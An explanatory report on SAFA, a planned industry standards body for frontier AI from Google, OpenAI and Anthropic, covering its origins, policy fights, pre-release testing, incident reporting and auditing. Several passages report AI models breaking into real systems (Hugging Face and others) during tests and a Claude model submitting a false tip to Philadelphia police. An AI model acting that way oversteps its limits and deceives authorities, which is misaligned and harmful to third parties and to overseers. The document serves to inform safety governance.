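# The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA): the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for an industry standards body

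## What is SAFA, and how much is known about it?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of an organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up to write common safety and security standards for the most advanced AI models. The three companies develop the Gemini, GPT and Claude models and compete for many of the same customers. The Information, a US technology news site, revealed the plan under that name on 24 September 2026 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its sources, described as people familiar with the matter, said the companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

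Nearly all other details come from that one article. It is paywalled, so most people who have read about SAFA have read another outlet's summary, often a Chinese one. The summaries agree on the outline but differ on a few important points, including whether the companies have already approached a candidate for chief executive. OpenAI has publicly confirmed part of the story, but no public confirmation from Google or Anthropic has surfaced.

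### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they used the term for models that would exceed the abilities of existing ones, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). That definition sets no fixed threshold. The frontier models of 2023 are now far behind, and two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular new model meets it. This vagueness did little harm while the term only described a field of research, but it becomes a practical problem once somebody has to decide which companies should submit to checks.

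An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a set of computer systems with known flaws and count how many it breaks into, or set it a task where cheating is the quickest way to finish and watch whether it cheats. Companies already run such tests under rules they wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first published set of these rules to September 2023. Sixteen companies publicly promised to adopt such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve companies had published a set. The Seoul promises are voluntary commitments, which means no law obliged the companies to make or keep them.

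News coverage of SAFA tends not to distinguish between standards, tests and audits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule requires a company to let outside biologists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous laboratory advice out of a new model, and to withhold the model if they succeed. The rule is a standard, and the biologists' attempts are a test. In an audit, someone later checks whether the biologists had the required access and whether the company reported their results honestly and acted on them. A model can pass the test while the company fails the audit, for instance because the biologists tested an earlier version than the one customers received.

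"Standard" also has a stricter meaning, which SAFA's standards would not meet at first. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), drawing on a guide from the international standards organisations, describes international standards as documents that are developed by consensus, approved by recognised bodies and reviewed every few years. A consensus among three companies would be narrow, and no government or established standards organisation is known to have recognised SAFA. A review every few years would also be far too slow for models that change every few months. For now, SAFA's standards would be closer to an agreed industry code, and whether they become more than that depends on who else accepts them.

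Audits are the weakest part of current practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and truly independent audits. Third-party auditors, meaning outside organisations that check a model or a company's safety practices, could provide such audits if someone decides who qualifies as an auditor. Deciding this is one of SAFA's reported functions.

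A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms. FINRA is private but works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an arrangement called supervised self-regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his idea as a standards body with industry funding and federal oversight. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which might later become a condition of market access. The plan that The Information described in September also has a private body, but no federal supervisor.

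### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 15 September, nine days before the name SAFA became public, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. The news agency AFP reported the statement, and The Straits Times published the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

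Also on 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with its two rivals on safety for several weeks. Bloomberg's report of the briefing, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), does not mention a standards body. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. According to a later Chinese report on the portal Sina (新浪网), *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026), Lehane also confirmed talks about a joint standards body. This fits the AFP story, so Bloomberg's reporter probably chose to leave the talks out.

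Only one of the three companies has confirmed the plan. Google and Anthropic would be unsurprising partners, since Hassabis had proposed such a body himself and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. But neither man's public statement confirms that his company is building this particular organisation.

OpenAI also cited FINRA as the model, and a government agency oversees FINRA. OpenAI's statement therefore doesn't support the later report's most disputed claim, that the companies would do without government oversight. That claim, the name and the launch date come only from unnamed sources.

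### What unnamed people told The Information

Earlier reporting gives some reason to trust those people. In mid-September, The Information had already reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, that the three companies were discussing a standards body and had begun before Amodei's public call. That report also relied on people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI confirmed the gist of it within days. By then, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a story for the US broadcaster Scripps News.

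The fullest summary of the 24 September article is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to 李, the planners want SAFA to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. They had also begun to discuss candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. If this is right, the planning is well past a general idea but has not yet produced a founding document.

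Several other outlets list much the same functions, but they mostly repeat the same reporting, so the half a dozen articles amount to roughly one source. Sina's account, which came from the Chinese newswire Cailianshe, went up at 1:23 a.m. on 25 September. Eleven minutes later the financial site 金融界 published *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), and both texts contain the same sentence contrasting a concrete system of tests and audits with vague ethical principles. Stan (2026) took the functions in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the main English-language summary, from reports that followed The Information's story, and noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the plan.

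One check is possible without a subscription. The Information's page for the article carries a public list of topic tags, which includes SAFA's full name, the Frontier Model Forum and several of the people whom 李 named as candidates. So the name and at least part of the candidate list come from the original reporting and are no invention of a summariser. The tags cannot settle the finer points, and on some of those the summaries differ:

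- **The chief executive.** 金融界 and 新浪网 both reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about the job. 李 listed him among several people under discussion for the leading posts, and added that the group had not formally approached some of them and that some might no longer be in the running. Stan wrote only that the working group had considered several well-known figures. These versions can all be true at once, but only the two shorter Chinese summaries, which share wording, put an approach to Krishnan himself on record.
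- **Government oversight.** The Information's opening sentence has the companies acting without it. The Hong Kong account, now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, has SAFA working without *direct* government supervision. The extra word may be a translator's caution. It would also fit an arrangement in which officials attend meetings or share test results but approve nothing.
- **How binding the standards would be.** now財經 called them voluntary. 李 described SAFA as a mechanism with more power to act than the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that, by the Forum's own description, works on best practices, research and information sharing. Both could be right about a body that companies are free to join and that then holds its members to the rules.
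- **Testing.** 李 wrote in one passage that SAFA would be able to take part directly in testing and evaluation, and in a later one that the working group was still debating it. 金融界 and now財經 both treated the matter as open, and the later passage is the one to believe.

### What the companies have not settled

The most important open question is probably whether SAFA would test models itself, since that would affect the organisation's size and cost. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing of this kind. 李 reported that some members of the working group doubted whether CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted more tests in addition to its own. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was still undecided.

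The companies had not decided on the membership either. SAFA itself would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. It is unclear how SAFA would enforce its standards on a company that had never agreed to them.

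Stan noted that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out, and none of the other summaries describes what would happen to a member that released a model in breach of a standard. The member might face a fine, expulsion, a critical public report, or no consequence.

These gaps make it hard to say what sort of organisation the three companies are planning. If SAFA neither runs tests nor punishes breaches, it would mainly publish documents and license auditors. That could still be useful, because there are few independent audits, but it would add only modestly to what the industry already has. If SAFA has its own testers and can impose real penalties, it would be much closer to a private regulator, and would raise much more serious questions about who gave three competitors that power.

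### Where the plan stands

As of 5 December 2026, SAFA remains a plan. Stan's account from 28 September appears to be the latest substantial one to use that name. There has been no known launch, charter or appointment since then, and no known announcement of a delay.

The silence is only weak evidence that the plan has failed. According to 新浪网, representatives of the three companies had been meeting regularly as a working group since July, and The Information's first report on the talks did not appear until mid-September. The group had therefore already worked for about two months without public reports, and the current silence has lasted only slightly longer. The silence does make the earlier of the two target dates, the end of 2026, less likely. To launch by then, SAFA would need a legal entity and someone to run it within four weeks, and there is no public sign of either.

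## How did the three companies come to plan it?

SAFA grew out of a proposal for a body that the US government would oversee. In July and August 2026 the White House considered a similar plan and drafted an order to carry it out, but the draft stalled. The three companies then went ahead with a version that has no overseer.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. He expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, within a few years. He thinks commercial and geopolitical rivalry is advancing AI faster than anyone can understand it.

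Hassabis described a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, in which the government would take part from the start. Under federal oversight, it would test models for national security risks together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing the largest models takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. According to Axios' interview with him, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted independent members to hold the majority.

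The body would use benchmarks, which are standard tests, to decide which models it covered. Any model above certain scores would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it openly. Models that scored lower, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would also encourage developers of frontier models to publish technical details, secure their networks, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

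Review would come in two stages. At first, a company could choose to share a new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Later, developers would need to pass the review before deploying a frontier model in the US market. Hassabis wrote that this second stage could follow quickly once the tests proved effective and robust. He didn't say who would decide that they had, which is a serious gap because that decision would turn a voluntary scheme into a licensing system.

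Under Hassabis's proposal, the companies would help write the tests at first. Because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, he wanted the body to build up its own secret tests over time and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies before he published. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, and SAFA's reported launch date still fits that target.

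Events in June had given the companies a practical reason to listen. The government had used export controls against Anthropic, which had to disable its most powerful models and then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Companies that can suddenly lose their main product may well be better off with a regulator that publishes its rules.

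Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already asked for something stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had portrayed political institutions as wise but very slow. According to Axios, he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. So in July the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both wanted federal regulation, and disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority.

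### The White House drafts an order

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Three days is too short to develop such a plan, so Hassabis's private briefings may have mattered more than his essay.

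Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan was meant to please Wall Street firms, which feared that new models would help hackers, and AI companies, which were frustrated by the government's improvised interventions. A strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also caused AI-related shares to fall, and officials had sped up their work in response. Much was still undecided, including what the tests would cover, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. Trump had not yet seen the plan.

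Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which also develops AI models, praised Hassabis's recommendations. According to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, in mid-August senior officials briefed Trump, and separately Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on a regulator that would test models before deployment.

By late August, a draft executive order called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. The article also reported that the order had stalled.

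### Why the order stalled

Stan, drawing on The Information's later story on SAFA, wrote that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarising the same story, blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations can be true, since the administration was already divided and the industry critics had an ally close to the president.

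That ally was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who still advised Trump. Sacks wanted a voluntary industry group like the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' body that rates films by suitability for children. On a podcast on 21 August, he argued that the film industry had avoided more intrusive government intervention by promoting its own standards. He mocked the FINRA-like plan as a vehicle licensing office for AI, where models would queue for approval. Wiles and Bessent favoured stronger oversight, according to 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that neither camp was proposing a government-run regulator. They disagreed about whether a government agency should back the private one.

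Sacks had won a similar argument in May, when Trump called off the signing of an earlier AI order on the day of the ceremony. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites reports that Sacks phoned the president that morning, after beginning to worry that a voluntary review could become mandatory. Hassabis proposed that step in his essay, so anyone who had opposed the May order for this reason had a stronger reason to oppose the new one.

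Zuckerberg's role in August is not entirely clear. He spoke to Trump by phone in the week of 17 August, and a senior White House official told Business Insider that he had objected to the regulator. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), a summary of that reporting, adds that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg reportedly argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. In a public essay that month, he wrote that a policy that delayed releases by even one month would put America's lead over China at significant risk. Hassabis's review could take up to 30 days, although a company might lose less time by running it alongside its own final checks.

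The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg had each lobbied Trump against the body. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that they argued it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also notes that the three men's companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure and stood to lose from slower releases. Their argument still deserves an answer, because companies that design a test have an advantage in passing it. Musk's position is the least clear. He praised Hassabis's plan in July and supported a slowdown in mid-September, but according to the Journal he was lobbying against the body at about the same time.

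The dates limit how much this lobbying can explain. Zuckerberg's call came before The Information reported the stall, so the call may have contributed to it. Duprey dated all three men's calls to the week before 17 September, when the order had already been stuck for some time, though 정 reported that the contacts took place over several weeks. The News International still described the proposal as alive on 4 September. Most likely, the split inside the administration held up the draft, and the calls then helped prevent its revival.

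According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the White House was not pushing for new AI rules.

If the unnamed sources behind this message are right, the companies had asked for a regulator rather than tried to escape one, and their plans changed when the government asked them to go first. The message cannot have started their talks, however, because the working group had reportedly been meeting since July, when the White House was still reviewing Bessent's plan. The companies probably began by preparing for a federally supervised body and later found that their part would have to stand alone.

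### Break-ins, resignations and a call to slow down

While officials argued, AI models were breaking into real computer systems. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

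李 wrote that the Hugging Face incident made the need for standards seem more urgent. The incident also exposed a weakness in Hassabis's original proposal to examine models shortly before release, because the break-ins happened during testing. A standards body that ran its own hacking tests could cause the same kind of accident. Rules on how to isolate a model during a test, and on what to report when isolation fails, would address the problem more directly than another examination before release.

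Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded to the government scrutiny that followed by asking for a larger role for industry. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported on 2 September that both companies wanted industry practices to develop alongside government oversight.

Pressure also came from the companies' own researchers. In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. The Straits Times reported both warnings in its story on OpenAI's confirmation of the standards body.

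The most influential intervention came between the two, on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He had long held that a company could push its rivals to compete on safety by building AI carefully and succeeding commercially, but he now thought this was not enough. He wrote that capabilities had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. The risks he named included loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and he warned that commercial competition could make them worse. He also called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

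Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call for a slowdown. Others distrusted the people making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. Huang called the talk of catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes", which made a new federal regulator look even less likely.

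The three companies were already talking when Amodei published his essay, so the essay did not produce SAFA, but it did make coordination between rivals a public issue. OpenAI's confirmation and Lehane's briefing followed three days later, on 15 September.

OpenAI was still seeking government action. On 21 September it asked the US government to lead a global effort to set standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The next day 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and called for both national and international standards, as Stan reported. One day later The Information published the name SAFA and the plan to launch it without government oversight. Altman's speech and the SAFA plan can be reconciled if OpenAI saw a private body as something it could build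 while governments decided what to do.

### What the plan lost on the way

Several parts of Hassabis's proposal survived. SAFA would still write the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and it would still help to build up a supply of outside auditors. The reported plan even adds something, since Hassabis's essay contains no general system for incident reports. The main differences are these:

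| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | SAFA as reported (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight, and joint testing with federal agencies | No oversight; division of work with CAISI undecided |
| Review before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Support for outside testing; no mandatory stage reported |
| Reach | Every frontier model, including foreign and open ones | Membership undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers probably outside the first round |
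| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | No such power reported |

Most of these losses follow from the first. A private body can refuse to certify a model, but it cannot keep the model off the American market. It also cannot make a Chinese developer, or an American one that hasn't joined, submit to a review. A slowdown would also be harder, because a company that pauses needs some assurance that its rivals will pause too, and the law may limit what competitors can promise one another.

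In its first year, SAFA might look much like the body Hassabis described, since his reviews would also have begun as voluntary. The difference would become clear the first time a company refused to take part or released a model that had failed its review. Under Hassabis's plan, the government could by then have made reviews compulsory. SAFA would have to rely on whatever its members had agreed to and on the embarrassment of a public dispute.

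No agency would oversee SAFA, which is close to what Sacks wanted. In that respect it resembles the film studios' association more than FINRA, though its reported functions go well beyond labelling products.

The overseer could still return, and the White House's reported message implied that the government might step in once the companies had agreed. Trump has since made that less likely. On 29 September, after a lunch with Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and other technology executives, he backed industry self-regulation, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House announced an industry pledge the same day. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the pledge to Zuckerberg, one of the main critics of the original plan.

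Amodei has kept asking for legislation. In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them voluntarily.

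## What would SAFA do?

SAFA would reportedly support outside tests of models before release, write rules for incident reports, turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices, and certify auditors. Versions of all four already exist, mostly on terms that each company sets for itself. SAFA would offer common terms, but its value depends on details that nobody has yet reported. Research on AI auditing and incident reporting gives a fair idea of what they would have to cover.

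### Outside tests before release

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside tests can confirm a company's own results, add independent methods and bring in expertise the company lacks.

Anyone writing a standard for these tests first has to choose which test to use. A "test for hacking ability" could be a set of exam questions or an attempt to break into a simulated company network, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

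SAFA would next have to decide how much testers may see. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* describes a range from shallow tests through the interface that customers use to full audits, in which outsiders examine training data and internal documents. Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the Claude models in this year's hacking tests ran without the safeguards of the released products, because a pre-release test is meant to measure what the model itself can do. A good standard would require both this kind of test and one with the safeguards on, which measures whether a customer could get the dangerous behaviour out of the product.

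Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They might reword the instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on the task or let it try again. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt. A test that allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, but if the attempts are independent, a test that allows 50 has a 92% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A real attacker could probably make 50 attempts. A pass mark therefore means little unless the standard also sets the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing power.

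After a test, somebody has to decide who sees the result. Companies now give testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. (Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards agency, NIST.) Under those terms, a tester who finds something alarming may be free to tell only the company, and may worry about being invited back. The article proposes publishing overall ratings, giving detailed findings to the company in confidence, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. SAFA could manage the ratings and the confidential findings by itself, but it would need the government's help with classified material because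 a private body has no power to classify anything.

Outside testing is growing, but its quality is uneven. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies had commissioned external reviews, but that these reviews were "far from independent" and the evaluations covered few risks and had weak validity.

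Rules on isolating a model during a test would have to apply to outside testers too. The Next Web reported that all four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems happened in tests built by the same outside partner. SAFA could require testers to prove that a test environment has no internet connection before a test starts, and to monitor it for outgoing traffic during the test.

### Should SAFA run the tests itself?

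The working group has not settled this question, but the members who worry about CAISI's limited resources have a good argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Industry-funded testers could reduce the backlog. A single testing body could also test every company's model the same way, using one pool of secret questions, which would make the results comparable.

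Nguyen and colleagues argue for keeping three jobs structurally and financially separate: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and running the evaluations. An organisation that did all three would grade models against its own definitions, and SAFA's founders would be selling many of those models. They also warn that a body with pre-release access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Qualified testers are also scarce, so SAFA would compete for staff with the auditors it is supposed to certify.

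SAFA should probably pay for shared tools and test environments and leave the testing to others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies fund these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. They would give the evaluations to institutions with a record of public-interest work, for example by pairing the security expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology. They admit that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. If the outside institutions fell behind, members would soon press SAFA to hire its own testers.

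### Rules for incident reports

In an incident report, a company discloses that its model or systems caused, or nearly caused, a safety or security failure. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system. These include the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to actual harm an incident must come, whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter can stay anonymous.

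Most of the other choices depend on what the reports are for. Reports meant to warn other developers should be quick and technical and should include near misses. Holding a company responsible requires verified facts and names, but a company that expects blame will be tempted to report less. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Lawyers at any of the three companies would want to know whether a report to SAFA could be used as evidence in a future lawsuit.

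Defining a reportable incident is hard. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. SAFA could write a definition faster than a federal agency, but its members would have an interest in a narrow one.

Today each company largely chooses what to publish beyond its legal duties. Anthropic describes its models' behaviour in a document published with each release and in risk reports every three to six months. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company is also trying to publish separate reports more often. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Some laws also set reporting deadlines. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline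 of 72 hours, and other deadlines depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case in Anthropic's October report shows how much a rule would have to cover. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it from submitting forms.

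Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic published its report two days later. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. By these dates, the delay was 81 days, including the 72 before Anthropic discovered the tip.

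A deadline that starts at discovery could therefore have saved nine days at most. The table applies some possible rules to the case.

| Possible rule | Latest date for telling the police |
|---|---|
| 72 hours after the event | 21 July |
| Review of every run on live websites within a week, then 72 hours | 28 July |
| 72 hours after discovery | 1 October |
| 15 days after discovery | 13 October |

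No company could reliably obey the rule in the first row, because it cannot report what it has not noticed. Anthropic would have met the last rule's deadline six days early. Only the second rule would have made a large difference, because it combines a deadline with a duty to look for incidents. That duty is feasible, since Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its hacking incidents. A routine check could be much smaller if it covered only runs in which a model can act on real websites.

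The severity level depends on whether the rule is based on the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. The Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic judged that this and the similar cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents. That is a fair judgment of the actual harm, but it was lucky that the spam filter stopped the tip. Otherwise, detectives could have spent days on a witness who did not exist, or begun to suspect a real person who fit the description.

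A middle level seems right because a model gave false information to a public authority, but no damage followed. SAFA could leave less of this judgement to the company by listing triggers in advance. For example, any unauthorised message to the police, a court or an emergency service might count as at least a middle-level incident, regardless of the outcome.

Anthropic told the police and the other agencies involved, and briefed the White House on the cases that concerned US government bodies. Its public report withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Other developers who send models to random web pages would have benefited from that detail, and from getting it sooner. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that companies send safety-critical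 information to the government and to each other, with key parts going to independent experts. In the Philadelphia case, a sensible rule would have Anthropic tell the police first, since the tip could mislead them, and then SAFA. SAFA would send the other developers a technical account without names within days.

### From promises to practices

SAFA would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made, since two companies can act very differently on the same promise. Their published policies have a lot in common, and METR found that they describe how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and internal accountability.

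The Future of Life Institute found examples of this in December 2025. Meta was the only company whose thresholds referred to real-world outcomes, but it set the trigger for action too high and left unclear who would make the decision. xAI had numerical thresholds, but its framework covered few risks and did not specify which safeguards the company would apply if a model crossed one.

A company might, for example, promise, "We will assess cyber risks before release and apply appropriate safeguards." Nobody can check whether a safeguard is "appropriate". A usable version that an outsider could check step by step might require a team outside the product group to run a listed set of hacking tests at least 30 days before release, with 50 attempts per task and the safeguards off. If the model scored above a set threshold, a named executive would have to delay the release until outside testers had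 confirmed that the safeguards worked. The company would keep a record of the decision for its auditors.

Precise rules can lock in a bad method. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. California responded by letting companies design their own practices, making them disclose the evidence and giving public bodies the means to verify it. The state still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. SAFA would face the same choice but could correct a mistake more easily, because it could revise a standard without waiting for a legislature.

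A new body may well be better suited to this job than the established ones. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, using rules against harmful bias in language models as their test case. They concluded that organisations such as ISO, the international standards body, should handle well-established problems and work with newer, more agile institutions that write detailed specifications for the latest technology. SAFA could be one of those institutions.

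According to the same interviews, however, companies had adopted few of the international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes were already publishing similar documents. Roberts and Ziosi also note that companies usually need an outside incentive, such as a law or customer demand, to adopt standards meant to prevent harm to others. In some industries a dominant buyer can make its suppliers obtain a certificate, but AI companies sell to customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that much influence. SAFA would start with three large adopters, its founders, but it would have little to offer a company that saw no advantage in joining.

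### Certifying auditors

Once a practice is specific enough to check, someone has to audit whether it is followed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as including deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors in more established industries draw extensively on such information, but even the best current AI assessments do not, so they fall short of this definition.

The paper proposes four assurance levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. SAFA could certify auditors for particular levels, since a small firm might be qualified to examine one product for a month but lack the staff and secure facilities to monitor a whole company.

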